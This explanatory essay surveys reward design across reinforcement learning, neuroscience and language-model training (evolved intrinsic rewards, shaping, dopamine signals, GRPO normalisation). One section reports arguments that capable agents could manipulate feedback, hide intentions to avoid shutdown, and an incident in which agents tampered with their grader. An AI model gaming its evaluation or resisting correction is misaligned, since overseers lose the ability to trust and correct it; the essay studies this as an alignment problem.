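The best reward for a hungry agent is 0.04 lower when the agent is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. This penalty probably helps because drinking relieves thirst immediately, while an agent rewarded only for eating has to learn the value of water from meals many steps later. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

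The 3,240 candidates include those based on hunger alone, so the best candidate overall was almost bound to do at least as well as the best hunger-only one. It is more informative that many candidates outperformed every hunger-only one, and that all of these penalised thirst.

In the second experiment, the agent has to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does in that time adds to its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty, which an observer who saw only that half of its life might call play. It was then ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

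Each of these agents still learned from one scalar, which combined hunger with thirst or with an interest in boxes, so the experiments are not evidence that selection for fitness produces separate modules. But they do show that fitness can affect an agent that never receives it as a signal, because fitness determined which reward the agent learned from, and so gave it a reason to drink.

### Rewards that evolved in a game

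Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used the same two levels in a much harder setting. Their agents played Capture the Flag in teams of two in the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Agents rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing, because an agent takes 4,500 actions in a game and one number at the end gives very little information about which of them mattered.

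The researchers instead gave each agent an internal reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent (which sends that player back to base) or letting the other team capture a flag. They trained 30 agents together, and each learned its policy from its own internal rewards, which started at random sizes. From time to time, the training system compared two agents by estimating from past games which one would win. Subject to a threshold, the weaker agent received a copy of the stronger one's policy and rewards. Each copied reward had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, so that the population kept trying new values.

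The result of a match was never part of these agents' rewards and affected them only through the copying, yet the agents became much better at winning. Synced (2019) gives their final skill rating as 1600, compared with 1300 for strong human players and 1050 for average ones. By the rating formula, a team of two agents, each rated 300 points above strong humans, should beat two such players in about 97 per cent of games. When Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, delayed the agents' vision by about a quarter of a second to match human reaction times, strong human players still won only 21 per cent of games against them.

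Early in training, the evolved reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. It later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Quake's own points system, which the experimenters used for comparison, has no penalty for conceding a capture.

The best agents also had a new kind of network that worked on two timescales, so their lead over human players doesn't measure the effect of the rewards. A better measure is a side test in which two copies of a trained agent collected flags without any opponents.

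| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Trained against itself on Quake's points | 9 |
| Trained in a population on Quake's points | 14 |
| Trained in a population on evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with the two-timescale network | 37 |

The second and third agents differed only in their rewards, so evolving the rewards raised the score from 14 to 23. But none of the four agents had trained on this version of the game, so it is an indirect test of how well they played the real game.

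People chose the 13 events and decided whether each should start as a reward or a penalty. Selection for winning then adjusted the sizes. Selection's role was limited, but it determined how much each reward counted relative to the others, which the cleaning robot's local rewards left open. The best sizes may also keep changing. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), when agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on how the others behave, so their reward functions have no clear point at which to settle.

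Vamplew and colleagues accept that pursuing a single scalar reward can lead to many internal rewards. Their example is taste, which rewards an animal immediately for eating nutrients that will benefit it later. They doubt that this is a practical way to build computer agents, because an agent with one scalar reward would have to modify its own internal structure. They think designers should write the separate rewards themselves, which they expect to be easier than writing one scalar that covers everything. Their objection doesn't apply to the Capture the Flag agents, because a process outside each agent changed its rewards. But a person had to supply the list of events, which is consistent with their advice that designers write the rewards.

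### Rewards that machines write and adjust

Singh and colleagues tested every candidate reward, which is feasible for a few thousand candidates but not for millions. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) instead treats the internal reward as a function with adjustable parameters. The method tunes these parameters to maximise the agent's total task reward over its lifetime, which can include many episodes.

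Language models can now write the candidates. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes the goal as finding the reward function r that maximises

F(L(r))

where L trains an agent on r and F measures the fitness of the trained agent. This is the optimal reward problem again. A language model might suggest 4 for sweeping and 1 for charging, but somebody still has to train a robot on those numbers and score it to find out whether they are any good. The fitness function can come from the user or from an automatic procedure. In the second case, one can ask the same question about the fitness function: what makes this measure a good one?

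In "Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton propose that user feedback keep adjusting the reward network while the agent is in use. They also consider building a separate agent for each measurable signal, such as cost or energy consumption, but a general-purpose system has to pursue whatever goal its user has.

Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the network gives the agent 1 point for every 1,000 steps and 1 point for every hour of sleep. A day with 12,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep scores 17, while a day with 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep scores 16. The agent therefore encourages late walks, and the user complains of exhaustion. If the network then doubles the points for sleep, the two days score 22 and 24, and the agent changes its advice. The user's satisfaction has determined how much sleep counts relative to steps, much as winning determined the relative values of the game events.

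Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the plan will fail for powerful agents because the signals are only stand-ins for what the user wants. An agent could raise the step count by strapping the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise, and it could increase sleep with drugs. Byrnes says these examples simplify the proposal, and user feedback should correct some of them. But an agent can manipulate feedback too. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines an agent that obtains good ratings by kidnapping the users' families. A penalty for lying has a similar weakness. It works only when somebody notices the lie, so the agent may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to be honest.

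Developers already deal with such problems by switching the agent off, editing its reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time. But a sufficiently good planner would see being switched off as an obstacle and might hide its intentions to avoid it. This objection applies to any global measure that acts on an agent from outside, because the measure no longer controls what the agent learns from if the agent can prevent its own correction. A losing agent in Capture the Flag couldn't stop the training system from overwriting it.

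Some current agents already interfere with their evaluation. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 involving about 1,200 agents with cybersecurity tasks. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. It also found cases of refusal and restraint, but didn't establish how the agents had acquired either kind of behaviour.

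### Calculating local rewards from a global one

Searching for rewards takes a lot of computation, because testing each candidate requires training an agent. A designer who has a formula for the global reward can sometimes calculate good local rewards directly.

Suppose two cleaning robots share a flat with 6 units of dirt in the kitchen and 2 in the hallway. One robot is enough to clean either room, and if both go to the same room, each collects half the dirt. The first robot is in the kitchen, and the second has to choose a room:

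| Second robot's choice | Dirt it collects | Total for both robots | Total without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Hallway | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

If its reward is the dirt it collects, the second robot goes to the kitchen, where it does only what the first robot would have done anyway. The last column shows its difference reward, an idea from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's work on collective intelligence. Each robot receives the global reward, G, minus what G would be without that robot. The second term doesn't depend on what the robot does, so if the others keep doing the same thing, any change in its behavior that raises its own reward raises G by the same amount.

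Giving both robots G itself would also send the second one to the hallway, but the difference works better in larger groups. With a hundred robots in a hundred flats, G varies for any one robot with the work of the other 99. Their contributions cancel out of the difference, which leaves each robot with a reward for its own flat. This is the kind of local reward that let Bagnell and Ng's learners learn from so little experience.

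The method requires someone to work out what would have happened without the robot, which is easy in a simulation but often hard elsewhere. The robots can also get stuck when no robot can improve G alone, even though two could improve it by changing together.

Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Locality Matters*, learn local rewards from data instead. A neural network estimates each agent's reward from that agent's own state and action, and training adjusts the estimates until their sum matches the global reward. They compare this to coaching a football team, where criticising the player who lost the ball is more useful than criticising everyone. They also warn that agents trained naively on local rewards can become greedy, so their method trains each agent to prefer what is best for the sum.

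No such sum fits the two robots exactly, because the value of going to the kitchen depends on where the other robot is. Zohar and colleagues allow for this by adding rewards that depend on small groups of neighbouring agents, though each reward becomes less local as it depends on more agents.

Potential-based shaping keeps the global reward and adds a local hint at every step. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number that estimates how promising each state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

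γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, a robot in the bedroom has to pass through the hallway to reach its dock, where it receives a reward of 10 and the task ends. With γ = 0.9, the direct route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The first move earns no reward, so a designer might add a bonus of 5 for entering the hallway, which raises the direct route's return to 5 + 9 = 14. But walking back and forth between the bedroom and the hallway forever earns the bonus on every second step and has a return of 5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 26.3, so the robot never docks.

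With shaping, the designer can set Φ to 5 in the hallway and 0 everywhere else. The robot then earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 for its first move, into the hallway, and 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 if it goes back to the bedroom. With the second step discounted, the round trip is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by walking in circles. Going on to the dock instead earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5, so the direct route is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as without shaping.

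This works for any potential. When a robot leaves a state, it loses the extra reward it gained by arriving there, so the extra rewards change every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The advantages in Marzi and colleagues' hierarchy have the same form, with the expected return as the potential.

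The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. The search by Singh and colleagues can select a reward whose optimal policy is bad for fitness, if a bounded agent does well while learning from it. Shaping rules out such rewards, so it is safer when the agent might become good enough to find the optimal policy.

### Does the outer measure have to be a scalar?

A difference reward subtracts one value of G from another, so G has to be a number. Selecting which of two agents to copy during training only requires a way to tell which one is better.

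The Capture the Flag system did use a number, because it estimated the winner from the agents' skill ratings. Such ratings rely on results being transitive, but strategies can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Direct comparisons would reveal the cycle, but selection based on them could keep replacing A with C, C with B and B with A without making progress.

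A partial ranking avoids cycles and can still eliminate bad rewards. Suppose a designer trains three cleaning robots on different local rewards and measures the dirt they collect and the charge they have left. Robot A scores (10, 5), robot B (8, 7) and robot C (7, 4). C is worse than A and B on both measures, so the designer can discard C's rewards and try variations on A's and B's without deciding how to weigh dirt against charge. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) mentions that Grunitzki and colleagues extended the optimal reward framework to a multi-objective evaluation function in 2017.

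Comparing agents gets harder as the number of measures grows. If two agents' scores are random and independent on k measures, the chance that one agent is better on all of them is 2 × (1/2)^k. That is one half for two measures, but only about 1 in 500 for ten, so the designer could rule out few agents. Real measures often rise and fall together, which makes more agents comparable, but a designer with ten measures will probably still want some way to trade one off against another. An owner who can buy only one robot also has to choose between A and B somehow.

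Natural selection seems to provide a scalar that nobody has to choose, the growth rate of a lineage, but it may not match any reward that an individual could pursue. Brennan and colleagues consider copies of an agent that must each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations only the copies that chose the task reproduce, and in the other 20 per cent only those that followed the rule do. An individual copy has the best chance of reproducing if it always chooses the task. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out in the first generation in which only rule-followers can reproduce.

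The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent follow the rule. Suppose each successful copy leaves three new ones. The population is then multiplied by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 in most generations and by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 in the rest, giving a long-run growth factor of about 1.82 per generation. A 90–10 split gives only about 1.74. These figures depend on every copy facing the same conditions and on unsuccessful copies leaving no descendants.

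No single reward can make each copy strictly prefer this random mixture, for the same reason that no scalar reward could make the cleaning robot prefer tossing a coin between two rooms to choosing either one. Selection could still produce the right mixture by randomly giving each new copy either a reward function for the task, with an 80 per cent chance, or one for following the rule, with a 20 per cent chance.

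## Does the brain use one reward signal or many?

An animal's many drives might be combined into one number that trains its whole brain, or each drive might train a different part. Most of the evidence concerns dopamine, which certain neurons release when events turn out better than expected.

The classical account is that the brain broadcasts a single reward signal. It rests on recordings that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published in 1997, which *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* summarises. Dopamine neurons in monkeys fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a visual cue came before the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, their firing dropped.

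The pattern matches a quantity called the reward prediction error. This is the reward just received, plus the reward now expected in future, minus what the animal expected a moment earlier. Suppose the juice is worth 10 and there is no discounting:

| Event | Reward | Expected afterwards | Expected before | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cue, after training | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
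| Juice after the cue | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| No juice after the cue | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The cleaning robot learned about its dock from the same quantity, correcting its estimate by half of the error.

The anatomy of the dopamine system seems well suited to broadcasting a single signal. *Synchronicity* (Beeler and Dreyer, 2019) reports that rodents have only about 20,000 to 40,000 dopamine neurons in the midbrain, but that a single one can reach about 6 per cent of the striatum, a region that helps select actions. If all these neurons send the same error signal, the brain must already have put food, water and pain into common units.

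Schultz still defends this account, and in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) he adds that a positive prediction error raises the animal's expectations, so it needs a better reward next time to get the same dopamine response. Over a lifetime, this pushes the animal towards better and better rewards.

### Neurons that respond to different things

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) describes the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors as one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But it also reports that dopamine neurons that project to different places have different genetic profiles and activity patterns, and that many of these activity patterns don't look like reward prediction errors.

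The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes how one such finding surprised Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton. His colleagues Ben Engelhard and Ilana Witten had recorded dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual T-shaped maze. Towers appeared on the left and right, and a mouse earned a reward by turning towards the side with more towers. Daw expected the standard reward prediction error to explain the recordings of about 300 neurons. Instead, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, some to the direction it faced and some to towers on one side. But the neurons responded to the reward itself in much the same way.

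Daw, Witten and their colleagues later proposed a model called Vector RPE, in which each neuron receives only part of the information about the mouse's situation. Suppose one neuron receives information about position and another about towers, and the mouse's expected reward is the sum of their contributions. A step forward raises the position's contribution from 2 to 3, while a tower on the side with fewer towers lowers the towers' contribution from 4 to 2. The first neuron's error is +1 and the second's is −2. These sum to −1, which is the classical error, because the total expected reward has dropped from 6 to 5.

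If a reward of 10 then arrives, each neuron receives half of it and subtracts its own contribution, leaving errors of 5 − 3 = 2 and 5 − 2 = 3. Both neurons respond positively to the reward, although they responded in opposite ways to the previous step.

The model also predicts that a tower on the side that is already ahead will produce a stronger response than one on the side that is behind, because it makes a correct turn more likely. The researchers went back to their recordings and found this pattern. Joshua Dudman, who works on a rival theory, told The Transmitter that the model fits the data qualitatively but not quantitatively.

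The vector RPE model divides the prediction error among dopamine neurons, but every neuron receives a share of the same scalar reward. If their dopamine mixes before it reaches the cells that learn, the mouse learns exactly as it would from one broadcast error. Variety among dopamine neurons is therefore weak evidence for separate rewards.

Whether the dopamine mixes is uncertain. Beeler and Dreyer note that 100 to 200 dopamine neurons influence each of the striatum's main cells, so a sharp signal requires many of them to fire together. In most recordings, only about a quarter of pairs of dopamine neurons have correlated firing rates. But in one experiment, the share of pairs with correlated variability rose from 34 to 66 per cent over 16 weeks of training. Beeler and Dreyer suggest that firing together amounts to a scalar "consensus" that something important is happening. *Feasibility of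 dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* (2023) uses a simulated network to argue that the same broad wiring could instead deliver several distinct error signals.

Some dopamine signals may not concern reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) trained rats to learn that one neutral cue predicted another before either was linked to reward. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the second cue, and later errors in predicting reward. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) finds that dopamine signals reflect both sensory intensity and reward prediction error, in a mixture that depends on the region.

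A few researchers would drop the reward prediction error altogether. Vijay Namboodiri proposes that dopamine instead marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. When mice repeatedly receive sugar without warning, the classical model predicts that their dopamine response will shrink, while Namboodiri's predicts that it will grow, as his team found. Joe Paton, who repeated the tests, told The Transmitter that prediction-error models can explain most of the data if researchers adapt their parameters. Namboodiri agrees but objects that no single version explains all the data.

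### A separate signal for song

Songbirds provide better evidence for separate training signals, because the signal and its destination are both fairly clear. Jesse Goldberg's laboratory found dopamine neurons that signal errors in a bird's own singing. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the recorded area project to the song-control system, and that these were the ones that carried the song error signal. Most of the neurons that project to other movement systems carried no information about song.

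The two systems can even respond to the same event in opposite ways. Bursts of noise during singing led birds to change the pitch of a syllable, as though the noise had spoiled it, but birds came to prefer places where they heard the noise. A flash of light, by contrast, drove them away from a place. Byrnes's argument that a song circuit and a circuit that allocates time need different rewards rests on this kind of conflict.

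Lesion experiments suggest that the song signal matters for learning. According to *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (2025), young zebra finches copy their tutor's song less well after losing dopamine in Area X, the part of the striatum devoted to song.

The signal also depends on whether a potential mate is present. Goldberg's team offered water to male birds while a female was responding to their song. The males' dopamine neurons stopped responding to the water and to errors in the song, and responded to the female's call instead. *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior* (2025) reports that some neurons in the same area fire more during song directed at a female and less during solitary song, while others do the reverse. These results are consistent both with the brain changing the weights of several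 fixed rewards during courtship and with it switching to a different reward.

In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes suggests that the brain uses both global and local reward signals. In his account, the global signal is a "Success-In-Life Reward", a rough stand-in for evolutionary fitness, which trains the areas that make broad decisions, such as whether to go out in the rain. Local rewards train narrower systems, such as the one for song. Other dopamine signals are corrections rather than rewards, because they indicate what a circuit should have done, such as flinching before a blow. Byrnes compares the three to the overall mark on an exam, a mark for each section and the correct answers.

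Ned's visual system shouldn't be penalised for noticing a spider, and Byrnes suggests that the area directing attention should even get a positive signal for spotting a lion hidden in the grass. He presents much of this as speculation. In a 2023 note about the post's errors, he says his views have changed mostly on how the brain's anatomy implements the scheme, so the division of labour is more useful than his map of where each signal goes.

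### Separate values for food and water

Song and foraging involve different circuits, but hunger and thirst compete to control the same movements. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) starts from an experiment in which rats learned that one lever went with sweet juice and another with unpleasantly salty water. Researchers then induced a state resembling salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats went to the salt lever at once, without first finding out that salt now tasted good.

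An agent that stores one value per lever can't do this. Reward Bases stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights them by current need:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

Here x is the animal's situation, each V is the expected return for one type of reward, and each m is the current strength of the corresponding need. Suppose the sweet lever has a value of 5 for sweetness and the salt lever has a value of 8 for salt, and the weights are 1 for sweetness and −1 for salt. The levers are worth 5 and −8, so the rat prefers the sweet one. If salt deprivation changes the salt weight to 1, the salt lever is immediately worth 8. A robot that stores a separate return for each type of reward can respond to its owner's new priorities in the same way.

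If needs never changed, Reward Bases would compute the same values as a learner with one summed reward. Its advantage comes entirely from storing the values for each type of reward separately until the animal has to choose.

Planning could also explain the rats' behaviour, since an animal that predicts salt can evaluate it by its current needs. Millidge and colleagues object that animals without a cortex, such as fruit flies, also adapt to their needs, so a simpler mechanism must exist. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine response to a food cue, without any new pairing of the cue with the food. Weighting by need and planning would both produce this result.

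The Reward Bases model predicts that individual dopamine neurons should favour some types of reward over others. To test this, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed the only suitable published data they knew of, which came from 19 neurons in one monkey. The monkey saw pictures that predicted various amounts of juice or banana. All 19 neurons responded more to pictures that predicted more valuable rewards, as the classical account requires. But in 7 of them, the strength of this effect depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one such neuron. When the researchers shuffled the reward types and repeated the analysis 1,000 times, the count never reached 7.

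One neuron fired less than usual after a picture that predicted the larger portion of banana, even though this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. Most of the others responded to both food and drink, in different proportions, so the monkey didn't have separate sets of neurons for the two. Millidge and colleagues show in a simulation that a network can still learn separate values from such mixed signals. They call their test on the monkey's neurons preliminary, and one monkey is too few for a firm conclusion.

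*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) reports on more neurons but provides less clear evidence for separate signals. The experimenters deprived mice of food or water on alternating days. Many individual neurons responded to both food and water cues, and more strongly to the cue that met the current need. In hungry mice, the average peak response across 84 neurons was 1.48 for the food cue and 0.51 for the water cue, in standardised units. A single error signal would also show this pattern if the brain weighted food and water by need before calculating the error.

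The simplest version of Reward Bases learns about food equally well whether the animal is hungry or full, but real animals don't. In one experiment, animals trained on a food cue when full later showed dopamine responses as though they had learned nothing. Millidge and colleagues therefore multiply each prediction error by the current need, so that need affects what the animal learns as well as what it chooses.

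### Putting the values back together

Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, also give up the single broadcast error, but they argue that Reward Bases combines its values unreliably. Reward Bases learns each value under the policy the animal is following. Suppose an animal is hungry for weeks and always turns left towards food at a junction where water is to the right. The amount of water it expects from the junction falls towards zero. When it gets thirsty, a larger weight on water can't restore that estimate. Russell and Zimdars's guarantee for this kind of learning doesn't apply, because it assumes fixed weights.

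Q-learning avoids this problem but has the illusion of control. In the preprint's example, an animal that likes two juices equally chooses left or right and then makes another choice. These payoffs reproduce the preprint's totals:

| First choice | Options afterwards | Average of the separate Q-values | Best actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 of juice A or 3 of juice B | (7 + 3)/2 = 5 | 7/2 = 3.5 |
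| Right | 1 of juice A or 9 of juice B | (1 + 9)/2 = 5 | 9/2 = 4.5 |

Each module counts on getting its own juice, so the two sides look equally good, although right is better.

In Mahajan and Seymour's solution, the agent maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving, rather than reward alone, and each module allows for some randomness in later choices. They show that the separately learned values then combine into an optimal policy, and in their simulations the values stay stable when priorities change. But the exact guarantee they cite applies when the overall reward is a kind of soft maximum of the separate rewards, which can be close to the largest one. A sum of the rewards may better describe an animal that needs both food and water. The evidence for the model is also limited to simulations and its fit with earlier findings, with no new recordings.

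The preprint treats a final scalar as computationally necessary for choice. That is true of its own method, which turns combined values into action probabilities, but a committee of modules with vetoes can choose a plan without ranking all the plans. Experiments are needed to determine whether brains use a common decision scale.

### Is there a common currency?

Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, call a single scale for valuing different goods a common currency. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) collects the evidence for it. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, rises with the value of food, money, attractive faces and many other goods. The activity also predicts how people trade one good for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability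 in Choice* (2023), which disputes the common currency, describes a study in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that brains can calculate economic values but doubt that they usually do. Researchers most often credit the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, with storing these values. Hayden and Niv point out that brain activity that rises with value may reflect attention or preparation for vigorous movement, because people attend to valuable things and move faster to get them.

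They also argue that people rarely need to assign a value to every option in order to choose. Someone offered an orange or a car will take the orange if they are very thirsty and the car if they have to travel. When two options are nearly equal, people can pick at random or repeat an earlier choice. They often seem to use shortcuts such as the priority heuristic, which compares options on one dimension and moves to the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. Such rules can produce cyclic preferences, which are impossible under a consistent scale of value.

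An animal could also learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE make an action more likely after a high return and less likely after a low one. In rock, paper, scissors, such a learner might learn to play each move with probability one third. Hayden and Niv argue that these probabilities are tendencies to act, not values.

Sripada replies that the return used to adjust those tendencies is itself a scalar that adds up different kinds of reward. The animal therefore uses a common currency as a training signal, even if it has no scalar decision scale when it chooses. Hayden and Niv largely accept the point about learning. They write that reinforcement learning presupposes rewards that can be added, but deny that these rewards have to be consistent across situations.

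For decisions that involve shortcuts, Sripada applies the common currency to strategies instead of options. Suppose one system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another simply recommends B. Their outputs aren't comparable, but the brain can still compare how well each system has performed and how much time and effort it takes. Sripada cites experiments in which this kind of cost-benefit model predicted people's choice of strategy better than simpler rules did. This is good evidence that the brain ranks strategies on a common scale, but it doesn't count against Hayden and Niv's claim about the options themselves.

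*Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) reports recordings from 322 single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery, and coloured bars showed each attribute separately. Only about 10 per cent of the neurons at any moment encoded the combined value of the chosen drink, while 20 to 30 per cent encoded a single attribute. A neuron's response to the attribute the monkey was looking at was weaker when the other drink scored higher on the same attribute. The neurons seemed to compare the drinks on each attribute separately.

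Yet the monkeys traded sweetness against probability, and a weighted sum of the two described their choices well. Suppose drink A scores 4 for sweetness and 2 for probability, drink B scores 2 and 5, and the weights are equal. Adding each drink's scores first gives A a total of 6 and B a total of 7. Comparing the drinks on each attribute first gives A an advantage of 2 in sweetness and a disadvantage of 3 in probability, which sum to −1. Both methods choose B by the same margin. A brain can therefore add up differences on a common decision scale without ever calculating a drink's total value.

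Switching off a brain area can test whether it is needed. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found that rats still chose normally with the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex switched off. This counts against the idea that this part supplies the common currency for comparing options, though another area could.

Other results suggest that the brain compares rewards on a common scale but changes how much each one counts depending on context. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains bid for snacks. Activity at some sites in the orbitofrontal cortex rose with the value of the snack on offer, while activity at others also depended on the value of earlier snacks. *Neural Dynamics of Adaptive Value Computation in the Human Brain*, a Caltech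 thesis, reports that when goals shift, some prefrontal areas first value each attribute according to the current context, and another then combines these values into one signal. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a review from August 2026, still lists whether choice always requires an integrated value as an open question.

### Rewards that depend on the goal

A person's goal can change what counts as a reward in the first place. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose an "intrinsically enhanced" model, in which people learn from

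ω × goal + (1 − ω) × points

where "goal" is 1 if the person got the best available option and 0 otherwise, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. With ω = 0.5, winning 1 point is worth 1 if the alternative was 0 points, but only 0.5 if the alternative was 10. The main rival theory, range adaptation, rescales each outcome between the worst and best available, which makes the same point worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

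Molinaro and Collins compared the models on seven data sets. In the largest, 800 people learned to choose between pairs of symbols. The better symbol in one pair gave 1 point with a probability of 75 per cent, and the worse symbol in another gave 10 points with a probability of 25 per cent. The experimenters then offered these two symbols together. The 10-point symbol was worth 2.5 points on average and the 1-point symbol only 0.75, but people chose the 10-point symbol just 42 per cent of the time. They had learned which symbol was the right answer in its original pair, so they often chose the worse one when the symbols were paired differently.

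The intrinsically enhanced model best fit the behaviour of about 34 per cent of these people, compared with 19 per cent for range adaptation, and other models did better for the rest. A new experiment separated the two theories more clearly by using options worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. Range adaptation values the middle option halfway between the others, whereas the intrinsically enhanced model gives its goal bonus only to the best option. The intrinsically enhanced model fit people's behaviour better in this experiment, a replication and a control experiment.

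Each person in this model still learns from one scalar, but the scalar changes with the goal. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) replaced points with abstract images. Participants learned which of three keys to press for each of six pictures, and a correct press produced an image that the experimenters had just labelled as the goal. People could learn from these images, but less well than from points, and their accuracy fell as the number of different goal images in a block rose from one to four.

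Molinaro and Collins suggest that a new goal takes up working memory until the person reduces it to a simple rule. In a further experiment with 51 people, a single feature, such as being filled in, identified every goal image in some blocks, while in others people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. People learned the correct keys more accurately when one feature was enough, even though the goal images appeared equally often in both kinds of block.

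## How are many rewards used to train today's language models?

A language model's training code shows exactly where many rewards become one number. Researchers still disagree about where this happens in a brain, or whether it happens at all.

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then often use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. One answer can earn several rewards. For a maths problem, a program can give 1 point for a correct result and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. No program can check medical advice this way, so a second model, the judge, compares the answer with a rubric, a checklist of criteria such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". All these rewards train the same network, and each update can move its parameters in only one direction, so the rewards have to be combined at some stage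 before the update.

### Adding before or after normalising

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

This rescaling is called normalisation. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

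When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and normalise the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this can erase differences between answers. Suppose the model writes four answers. Only the first is correct, and only the second and third have the right format:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Advantage if the code adds first | Advantage if it normalises first |
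|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.87 = 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 + 0.87 = 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 + 0.87 = 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 − 0.87 = −1.37 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them encourages the correct answer and the two wrong ones equally. GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately and then adds them, so it encourages the correct answer more. It then rescales these sums over the whole batch of questions, which doesn't change their order.

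*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves in general that when the code adds the rewards before normalising them, any two mixtures of rewards with the same total produce the same signal. *LightningRL* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an accuracy reward of 1 or −1 far outweighs a finer-grained reward and leaves many answers almost tied. Normalising each reward separately greatly reduced the number of near-ties.

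It is less clear that the erased difference should have counted. A designer who gives correctness and format equal weight in effect treats answers 1 and 2 as equally good. Normalising first favours answer 1 only because correct answers were rarer in this group than well-formatted ones. If the two reward columns were swapped, the wrong answer would get 0.63 and the two correct ones 0.37. How much one reward counts relative to the other therefore varies from question to question. Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting also rescaled rewards, but by the same factors in every situation.

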